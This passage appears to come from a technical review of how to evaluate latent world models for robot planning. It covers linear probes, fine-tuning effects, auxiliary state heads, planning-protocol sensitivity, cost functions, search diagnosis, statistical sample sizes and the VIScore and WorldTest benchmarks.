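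Other work aims to recover each hidden variable separately. *DSReg* (2026) aims to give each one its own coordinate, up to sign and order. This would make a latent easier to interpret but wouldn't improve a linear probe's score, since the probe can already undo a rotation. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses the variation that actions cause to identify separate variables without assuming Gaussian transitions. Guarantees of that kind usually allow each variable to be stretched nonlinearly, which could make the variables harder to decode linearly and distort distances.

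### The observer effect

Outside these idealised worlds, the method researchers use to measure what a network has learned can change the answer. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning alters the features it is meant to test, and they share Hewitt and Liang's concern about powerful probes. They recommend training a linear probe on frozen features, using the same weights at every time step, and testing it on simulations whose physical settings differ from those in training.

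For networks that predict a change and add it to the current state, they derive a bound of the form

probe error ≤ C₁ε + C₂K² Var(x) + a small term for the time step

Here ε is the network's prediction error, x is the physical state, and K measures how strongly the target quantity curves as the state changes. K is zero for a quantity that is linear in the state. Under this bound, a linear probe can fail because the network predicts poorly or because the target is strongly curved, so a low score doesn't identify the cause.

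They tested the approach on three fluid simulations, where the target was total internal energy, and on the orbit model that Vafa and colleagues had fine-tuned, where the target was gravitational force. The table gives the average percentage error under the new physical settings.

| Method | Turbulent gas layer | Red supergiant | Supernova | Orbits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, frozen features | 36.9 | 18.2 | 140.4 | 24.5 |
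| Small-network probe, frozen features | 37.2 | 19.1 | 125.5 | 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 32.5 | 23.4 | 65.0 | 45.3 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 41.2 | 21.1 | 18.3 | 81.5 |
| Linear regression on raw input | 58.5 | 88.2 | 142.1 | 65.2 |

The supernova column is the best evidence that fine-tuning can hide a failure. The networks predicted the supernova poorly, with an error of at least 0.30, compared with 0.02 for the best network on the supergiant. The linear probe also failed, consistent with these poor predictions, but full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18.3% by teaching the network the task. On orbits, fine-tuning did the opposite and made a network that had encoded the force appear not to have encoded it. The correlation between predicted and true force was 0.91 for the linear probe and 0.05 after full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also made speed and distance from the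 star harder to decode from the deeper layers, while the planet's mass remained as easy to decode.

The case against nonlinear probes is much weaker. The small network's errors are close to the linear probe's on three of the four systems, and it also fails on the supernova.

The fluid results are also weaker evidence of learned physics than they seem. In the turbulent layer, internal energy is 1.5 times the pressure summed over the whole volume, and pressure is one of the network's inputs, so a network could pass the test by preserving the pressure. The raw input probably scored poorly because its baseline fitted weights to the flattened input, while the feature probe used the same weights at every point in space.

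In the orbit experiments, Internò and colleagues chose the layer to probe by its performance on the 50 test sets, which favours the linear probe. Every fine-tuning example had the same star mass, although the mass varied in the original training data. They think this lack of variety contributed to the damage from fine-tuning, so more varied data might do less harm.

Vafa and colleagues used fine-tuning to test how networks extrapolate, and found that networks that did better on this test also learned related tasks better. A network can represent a force in a linearly decodable way and still fail to use it when learning something new. The linear probe is therefore the more relevant test for a planner that keeps its encoder frozen, while fine-tuning is more relevant for a policy that will retrain the encoder, as DINOv3's large improvement after fine-tuning illustrates.

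### Training a model to make the state readable

If a readable state helps planning, training a model to make the state readable should raise planning success. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding a small head to LeWM during training. The head predicts the positions and sizes of boxes around the important objects, encoded as sines and cosines, and is discarded before planning.

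In one task, the agent moves one ball to a target while another ball bounces. LeWM encoded the bouncing ball but encoded little about the one the agent controls. A linear probe's predictions of the controlled ball's position had a correlation of only 0.16 with its true position, and LeWM reached the target in 1.1% of episodes. With the head, the correlation was 0.997 and the success rate was 92.4%. SIGReg had prevented collapse in both models, so the probe revealed a failure that a check for collapse would have missed.

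The gains on the usual tasks were smaller. Each cell gives the result for LeWM, then for LeWM with the head.

| Task | Linear probe's squared error | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 0.057 → 0.030 | 91.2 → 95.2 |
| TwoRoom | 0.0038 → 0.0026 | 84.0 → 86.0 |
| Reacher | 0.230 → 0.229 | 84.8 → 89.6 |
| Cube | 0.367 → 0.362 | 66.4 → 70.0 |

On Reacher, success rose by almost five points although the state became no easier to decode, so either the head helped in another way or the gain is noise. On PushT, the nonlinear probe's error hardly changed (0.0055 without the head, 0.0058 with it). The head put information that LeWM already had into a more linear form.

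Zhu, Penachio and colleagues also report lower prediction error. They found the head particularly useful on PushT when training data were limited, though it didn't help with the very smallest datasets. In their main version, the head trains both the encoder and the predictor. In a comparison on the task with three bouncing balls, the success rate was 81.2% for this version, 73.6% when the head trained only the encoder, and 1.1% for LeWM, so most of the benefit on that task comes from a better representation.

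In *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a state head that takes two successive latents as input, so it can learn velocities as well as positions. They compared a model trained with only an inverse-dynamics head to one trained with both heads. Averaged over three training runs, adding the state head raised success from 94% to 100% on TwoRoom, 63% to 85% on Reacher, 83% to 98% on PushT and 85% to 87% on Cube.

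### Which quantity became readable

These experiments are better evidence of cause than Dong and colleagues' correlation between state probes and robot success, because they change one part of the training. The encoders in that correlation also differ in data, size and training method. But in the task with one bouncing ball, adding a head changed more than readability. It also raised the rank correlation between latent distances and the controlled ball's movement from about 0 to 0.43, and that increase alone would help LeWM's planner.

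*Is Forward Prediction Enough?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate heads for two kinds of physical information. One predicts the robot's current state from a single latent, and the other predicts the change in its joint angles from two latents up to three steps apart. The table shows average linear-probe correlations on Cube for the state and for quantities that describe change, such as velocities and actions, followed by success.

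| Heads used in training | State probe | Change probe | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeWM) | 0.68 | 0.62 | 80.7 |
| State | 0.93 | 0.72 | 81.3 |
| Change | 0.69 | 0.67 | 93.3 |
| Both | 0.94 | 0.75 | 95.0 |

The state head made the state far more readable but had almost no effect on success, while the change head improved success but had little effect on how readable the state was. Even choosing between these two models by their scores on the probe for change would have favored the wrong one, since the probe scored 0.72 with the state head and 0.67 with the change head.

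The planner may explain this. Yan and colleagues used a small network that takes the current and goal latents and outputs an action, so it has to use the difference between the two latents, which is what the change head trains. They also trained this planner only briefly. LeWM reached 89.7% with twenty times as much planner training, so part of the advantage is faster learning.

The heads improved forecasts too, although this planner doesn't use them. After 30 prediction steps on Cube, the squared error in the latent was 0.049 with both heads and 0.149 without. Both models use SIGReg with the same weight, so their latent errors are more comparable than usual.

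Cheung and He repeated their five extra epochs of LeWM training with a state head added and found no benefit from it. On TwoRoom, the error in the predicted state fell by 91.8%, slightly less than the 93% drop without the head. Planning success with and without the head differed by at most 1.3 points on any of three tasks, well within the noise. If they had trained only the version with the head, they would have credited the head with the entire improvement.

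This result doesn't rule out a benefit from training with the head from the start, as in the other three studies, because five epochs at a low learning rate may be too little to reorganise a finished encoder. But the result does make small gains hard to trust. Cheung and He's unmodified model scored from 58% to 84% on Cube depending on the test's random seed, so the 3.6-point gain that Zhu, Penachio and colleagues found there could easily be chance, but the ball results are far too large to be chance.

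### Conditions for an informative probe

A linear probe is a reasonable guide to forecasting and planning under the following conditions.

- The target is a state variable or an effect of actions that the task needs, and it has its own score. With three bouncing balls, LeWM's probe had a correlation of 0.80 averaged over all positions but only 0.24 for the ball the agent controls.
- The targets include velocities when the task depends on motion, and the probe reads enough successive latents to recover them. Zhu, Penachio and colleagues' head read one latent at a time, and adding velocities to its targets in the three-ball task went with a drop in success to 55.0%.
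- The results include the controls described earlier, such as an untrained encoder, and the researchers choose the layer and other settings without using the test data.
- The models under comparison share their data, architecture and length of training. If one model receives extra training with a new loss, another needs the same extra training without it.
- A separate test checks whether latent distances rank outcomes correctly, if the planner uses distances. Only a latent close to a rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the variables in the task's cost would make this test unnecessary.

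## Is planning success itself a fair test of a representation?

Most of the experiments so far judge a probe, or another proxy, by how well it predicts closed-loop success. But a success rate reflects the encoder, predictor, cost function, search and choice of goals together. TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards with inaccurate long rollouts, and a model with an excellent representation can fail because of its planner or the test setup. In one case, the same weights had success rates ranging from 8% to 84%.

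### One model, two published tests

That case comes from *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, which tested LeWM's published weights on TwoRoom under two conflicting sets of instructions from LeWM's developers. The settings in their code place the goal 25 frames ahead in a recording and allow 50 steps, while the appendix of their paper places it 100 frames ahead and allows 150. Over 50 episodes, the agent succeeded 84% of the time under the first set, close to the published 87%, and 14% under the second. On the same 50 episodes that gave 84%, it succeeded only 8% of the time when the goal was the target stored with each recording.

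The recordings make the distant goals unusual. No recording is longer than 101 frames, so a goal exactly 100 frames ahead can come only from the 6,056 that ran to the time limit. The data-collection program reached its own target in only 91 of these. The goals are still reachable, since a simple controller that knew the true positions reached all 220 in a related test.

A planning test can also fail because its images differ from the training images, as happened in the reproduction. For three training runs, the researcher tested planning in a small imitation of TwoRoom with a slightly different border and door. Every model did worse than random actions, although linear probes on real TwoRoom frames gave an R² of 0.99. In the latent space, a typical image from the imitation was 61 units from the nearest training image, while neighbouring training images were about 2.4 units apart.

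Goal distance matters on PushT too. In *VIScore*, Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) retested LeWM on new episodes and compared its results with published ones for DINO-WM. They gave the agent twice as many steps as the recording took to get from the start to the goal.

| PushT success (%) | 25 steps | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 91 | 44 | 21 |
| DINO-WM | 84 | 55 | 17 |
| DINO-WM with hierarchical planning | 89 | 78 | 61 |

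LeWM plans more successfully than DINO-WM at 25 steps but less successfully at 50. At 75 steps, the choice between the two models matters far less than whether planning is hierarchical, with a high-level planner setting intermediate targets for the ordinary planner. The DINO-WM figures come from another study's test episodes, so small gaps in the table are weak evidence of a difference between the models.

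### Lower prediction error, worse long-range planning

The TwoRoom reproduction compared three checkpoints (saved sets of weights) on the same episodes. In the table, a model that predicted that nothing moves would get an error of 1.

| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goal 25 away, 50 steps (%) | Goal 100 away, 50 steps (%) | Goal 100 away, 150 steps (%) | Context frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
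| Early reproduction | 0.829 | 78 | 54 | 80 | 1 |
| Published LeWM | 0.410 | 84 | 12 | 14 | 3 |
| Corrected reproduction | 0.116 | 94 | 20 | 26 | 3 |
| Random actions | – | 18 | 0 | 2 | – |

Models with lower prediction error succeed more often on nearby goals, but the least accurate model plans best by a wide margin on distant ones. The paper concludes that choosing by prediction error would have selected the worst of the three checkpoints for distant goals. Its own figures rank that checkpoint second, though its lead over the last-place checkpoint at 50 steps is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Choosing it would still have meant 26% success, compared with 80% for the best checkpoint.

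Extra time mainly helped the early checkpoint. The other two tended to overshoot, and with 50 steps they finished, on average, further from the goal than an agent acting at random.

The planning failure may be due to context length rather than prediction accuracy. The early checkpoint uses one frame of context and the other two use three, and the paper cautions that three checkpoints aren't enough to separate the two effects. A fourth checkpoint, with 66% success on distant goals, could help separate them, but the reproduction lists its context as three frames, while a sequel by the same researcher lists it as one. If it used three, a longer context isn't enough on its own to cause the failure.

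### Changing only the cost

The sequel, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), offers an explanation based on the planner's cost function. In the corrected reproduction's latent space, the average distance between two positions rises from 15.9 when they are less than 20 units apart to 20.7 at 100 to 120 units, then falls to 19.9 beyond 150. A planner far from its goal can therefore lower the cost by moving further away. The four checkpoints ranked in the same order by success on distant goals as by how well latent distance tracked real distance.

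Singh then replaced the cost function without retraining the encoder or predictor. One replacement uses a linear probe to decode the agent's position and measures how far that position is from the goal in the room. Another uses a small network, trained on pairs of recorded frames, to estimate how many steps separate two latents. The table shows success on goals 100 frames away, with 150 steps allowed.

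| Cost | Corrected reproduction (%) | Published LeWM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Squared latent distance | 26 | 14 |
| Distance between decoded positions | 88 | 70 |
| Learned number of steps | 98 | 34 |

A linear probe would have been a better test of these encoders than the original planning test. It recovered position with an R² of 0.99 from one encoder and 0.96 from the other, and that information was enough to solve most of the tasks once the planner used it.

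Real distance is also an imperfect cost, because it ignores the wall. For positions equally far apart, the learned cost was 24% higher on average when the wall lay between them, which may be why it did better than real distance on the corrected model. Singh attributes the learned cost's poor result on the published weights to predicted latents that stray too far from those the encoder produces. Training the network on predicted latents as well still gave only 34% success.

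When the cost function uses decoded positions, the model with the lower prediction error also plans better, succeeding 88% of the time against 70% for the other model. Singh says that a sound cost function removes the conflict between accuracy and planning, but didn't try the new cost functions on the early checkpoint, so we don't know how it would rank under them. These results come from one simple environment and one training run per checkpoint.

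### Scoring a step the agent never reaches

A planner can fail even with perfect predictions and a perfect distance measure if it scores the state at the wrong time step. Suppose an agent on a line is 2 units from its goal and can move 1 unit per step. It plans five steps ahead but carries out only the first before planning again.

| Plan | Distance after step 1 | Distance after step 5 | Sum over all five steps |
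|---|---|---|---|
| Move twice, then wait | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wait three times, then move twice | 2 | 0 | 7 |

If the cost is the distance after step 5, the plans tie. A planner that keeps choosing the second plan will wait forever, because it always replans before the agent moves. Scoring the distance after step 1 fixes this, and so does using a running cost, which adds up the distances along the way.

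Vesessook and Yang (2026), in *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, found this fault in planners for LeWM-style models. Scoring the last step the agent would actually carry out repaired planning on PushT and TwoRoom, and using running costs substantially repaired it on a broader set of tasks. Maes and colleagues carry out the whole plan before replanning, so this fault can't explain LeWM's original result on TwoRoom.

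Correct timing was not enough on a deceptive version of TwoRoom, where the route to the goal runs through a distant door. Planning with the best scalar cost that Vesessook and Yang computed from the latent succeeded 26.5% of the time. Giving a local controller a series of waypoints raised success to between 78.8% and 92.7%, so the low score alone would have been a poor reason to reject the representation. The improvement doesn't prove that the world model was responsible, however, because retrieving the nearest recorded example also worked well.

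### Did the search miss a good plan?

A planner also fails if it never tries a good plan. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, test for this by calculating the planner's cost for the recorded actions that produced the goal. If that cost is lower than the cost of every candidate the search tried, the model would have ranked the recorded actions first, and the search missed them. Otherwise the model's scoring is at fault.

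The search was at fault in 29 of DINO-WM's 34 failures on PushT, but in none of its 67 failures on short robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. On the MetaWorld tasks, costs that Jia and colleagues calculated from real end points separated success from failure well, but costs calculated from predicted end points did no better than chance. The predictions were at fault, as in the earlier test that scored the same candidates both ways.

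The diagnosis matters for choosing a remedy. With four times as many candidates per round, DINO-WM solved 70 of 96 PushT episodes instead of 62, but 43 of 112 MetaWorld tasks instead of 45. Starting the PushT search from similar recorded action sequences raised the number of episodes solved to 80 without extra planning computation. A researcher who compared two encoders with a weak search could easily mistake a gain of this size for a better representation.

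Planning success is not a useful test of a representation if the goal lies beyond the planner's horizon. MetaWorld's official version places the goal 100 steps away, but the planner only plans 30 steps ahead, so even the expert's first 30 actions may not score well. Success rates should also be compared with a baseline. On a set of RoboCasa tasks, two world models solved 75 and 80 of 90, but a robot that stood still solved 69.

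### How many episodes are enough?

If an agent's true success rate is p, the standard error of the rate measured over n independent episodes is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's true planning success rate is 50%, a rate measured over 150 episodes has a standard error of 4.1 percentage points, so it will usually fall within about 8 points of the true one. The difference between two such models has a standard error of 5.8 points, so it has to reach about 11 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With 50 episodes, the standard error of a single rate is 7.1 points. Reliably measuring a difference of 3 points takes thousands of episodes per model.

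Testing both models on the same episodes helps, because only episodes with different outcomes count. The corrected TwoRoom reproduction scored 94% on nearby goals and the published weights scored 84%, a gap that comes from five episodes only the corrected model solved. If the models were equally good, all five would favor the same model about 6% of the time. A larger test can confirm smaller gains, though the interval may barely exclude zero. When Lu and colleagues combined three versions of LeWM, the 2.4-point gain on PushT had an interval from 0.4 to 4.5 points.

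The 4.1-point sampling error doesn't include variation between training runs. If the true success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined uncertainty about the training method is √(4.1² + 5²), or about 6.5 points. Testing the same trained model on a million episodes would nearly eliminate the sampling error, but the 5 points from training would remain.

Reporting only the best checkpoint also biases the success rate upward. Wu and colleagues trained VIS-WM, a version of LeWM with a different regulariser, and according to their *VIScore* model card, they reported the epoch with the highest success on the usual test episodes. On TwoRoom, that epoch scored 97%, ten points above LeWM's published result. On new episodes, VIS-WM averaged 92% and LeWM 90%. If ten checkpoints all had a true success rate of 80% and independent errors over 50 episodes, the best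 score would be about 9 points too high on average. Real checkpoints from one run fail on many of the same episodes, so the bias is probably smaller.

### Estimating planning quality without planning

Wu and colleagues designed VIScore to estimate a model's planning quality with less computation than a full test. The score is the product of three numbers, each between 0 and 1.

- Veracity compares the rollout error with the precision the task requires. It is erf(d / (2√2 σ)), where d is the latent distance that corresponds to the task's tolerance, σ is the typical error after five prediction steps, and erf is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. If σ equals d, veracity is 0.38. If σ is half of d, it is 0.68.
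- Influence measures whether different actions lead to distinguishable outcomes. It uses empowerment, ½ ln det(I + E⁻¹S), where S describes how much the predicted outcomes vary with the actions and E describes the prediction error. In one dimension, if S is 99 times E, empowerment is 2.3 nats, which corresponds to about ten distinguishable outcomes. Influence is empowerment divided by 82, with a maximum of 1.
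- Sobriety measures how rarely a search exploits the model's errors. The goal is a point that a demonstrator really reached, so no other actions could do better. Sobriety is the share of 64 such cases in which a small search fails to find actions with a lower predicted cost than the demonstrator's.

A model with a veracity of 0.68, an influence of 1 and a sobriety of 0.5 would therefore score 0.34. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each of three measures and planning success, pooled across tasks when there is more than one.

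| Checkpoints tested | Linear probe for the state | Empowerment | VIScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 used to develop the score | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 103 from other training runs | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.91 |
| 23 from four other methods | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 20 on a new maze task | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The model card gives pooled correlations of 0.90 for VIScore and 0.82 for raw empowerment. The VIScore figure agrees with the paper, but the empowerment figure is far above the paper's figures for the two largest groups, so the size of VIScore's advantage is uncertain. Within single tasks, empowerment does about as well as VIScore. The state probe is weaker but still informative, with correlations of 0.38 on PushT, 0.65 on Reacher and 0.71 on TwoRoom among the 103 checkpoints.

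These groups include checkpoints from every stage of training, and telling a half-trained model from a finished one is easier than ranking several good ones. The pooled figures exclude Cube because its success rates differed by no more than the noise. VIScore's correlation with success on Cube was −0.29, and Wu and colleagues note that VIScore doesn't measure whether the gripper closes on the cube, which decides success.

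Computing the score takes about 7 seconds per checkpoint on one H100 processor, while a 50-episode planning test takes at least twenty times as long. But the score requires recorded demonstrations and physical measurements to set the tolerance. The score also worked with several other planners, but its pooled correlation fell to 0.12 with a gradient-descent planner that started from a single guess.

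VIScore can miss a misleading latent distance. In the earlier example of a stretched latent with exact dynamics, the rollout error is zero, so all three components equal 1 even though the planner picks the worse plan. The score would also miss that TwoRoom's latent distance levels off far from the goal, because it is computed over only five prediction steps.

Selecting models by VIScore could also weaken its link with success. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of many models will tend to get one whose score overstates its ability, just as picking the best epoch favours lucky test results. Training a model to raise the score is riskier, because the search used to measure sobriety tries 512 action sequences, while the full planner tries 9,000 on PushT. Training could therefore remove the errors that the smaller search finds and leave others for the planner to exploit. The published correlations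 don't cover either situation.

### New tasks after learning

Tests on new tasks make it harder to succeed by repeating familiar behaviour. Wu and colleagues trained LeWM with PushT's T-shaped block and tested it on six other shapes. It succeeded in 79% of episodes with goals 25 steps away and 44% with goals 75 steps away. The second figure is about twice its success rate with the T, perhaps because some of the goals needed less pushing. The goals came from replaying actions recorded with the T, and some of the new shapes stop moving early in the replay.

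*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader test called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment without rewards, for as long as it likes, and can restart it. The agent knows what type of task will follow but not the details. The test then changes the environment, sets a goal and scores only the agent's actions, so it can compare people and programs without examining their internal representations.

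The AutumnBench benchmark has three tasks in each of 43 grid worlds. In the first, the agent fills in hidden parts of the final image in a sequence. In the second, the environment's rules change, and the agent must identify when events first depart from what the old rules would produce. In the third, the agent must find a series of actions that reaches a target arrangement. A long-horizon planning test covers only the third task, and an agent might pass it with a memorised routine that wouldn't help it notice changed rules. In experiments with 517 people and five frontier AI models from 2025, the people did substantially better.

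WorldTest is better for testing an agent's general understanding of an environment than for comparing encoders. Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap between people and models to differences in how they explore and revise their beliefs. An agent with an excellent representation could still score poorly because it never tried the action that would have revealed a rule.
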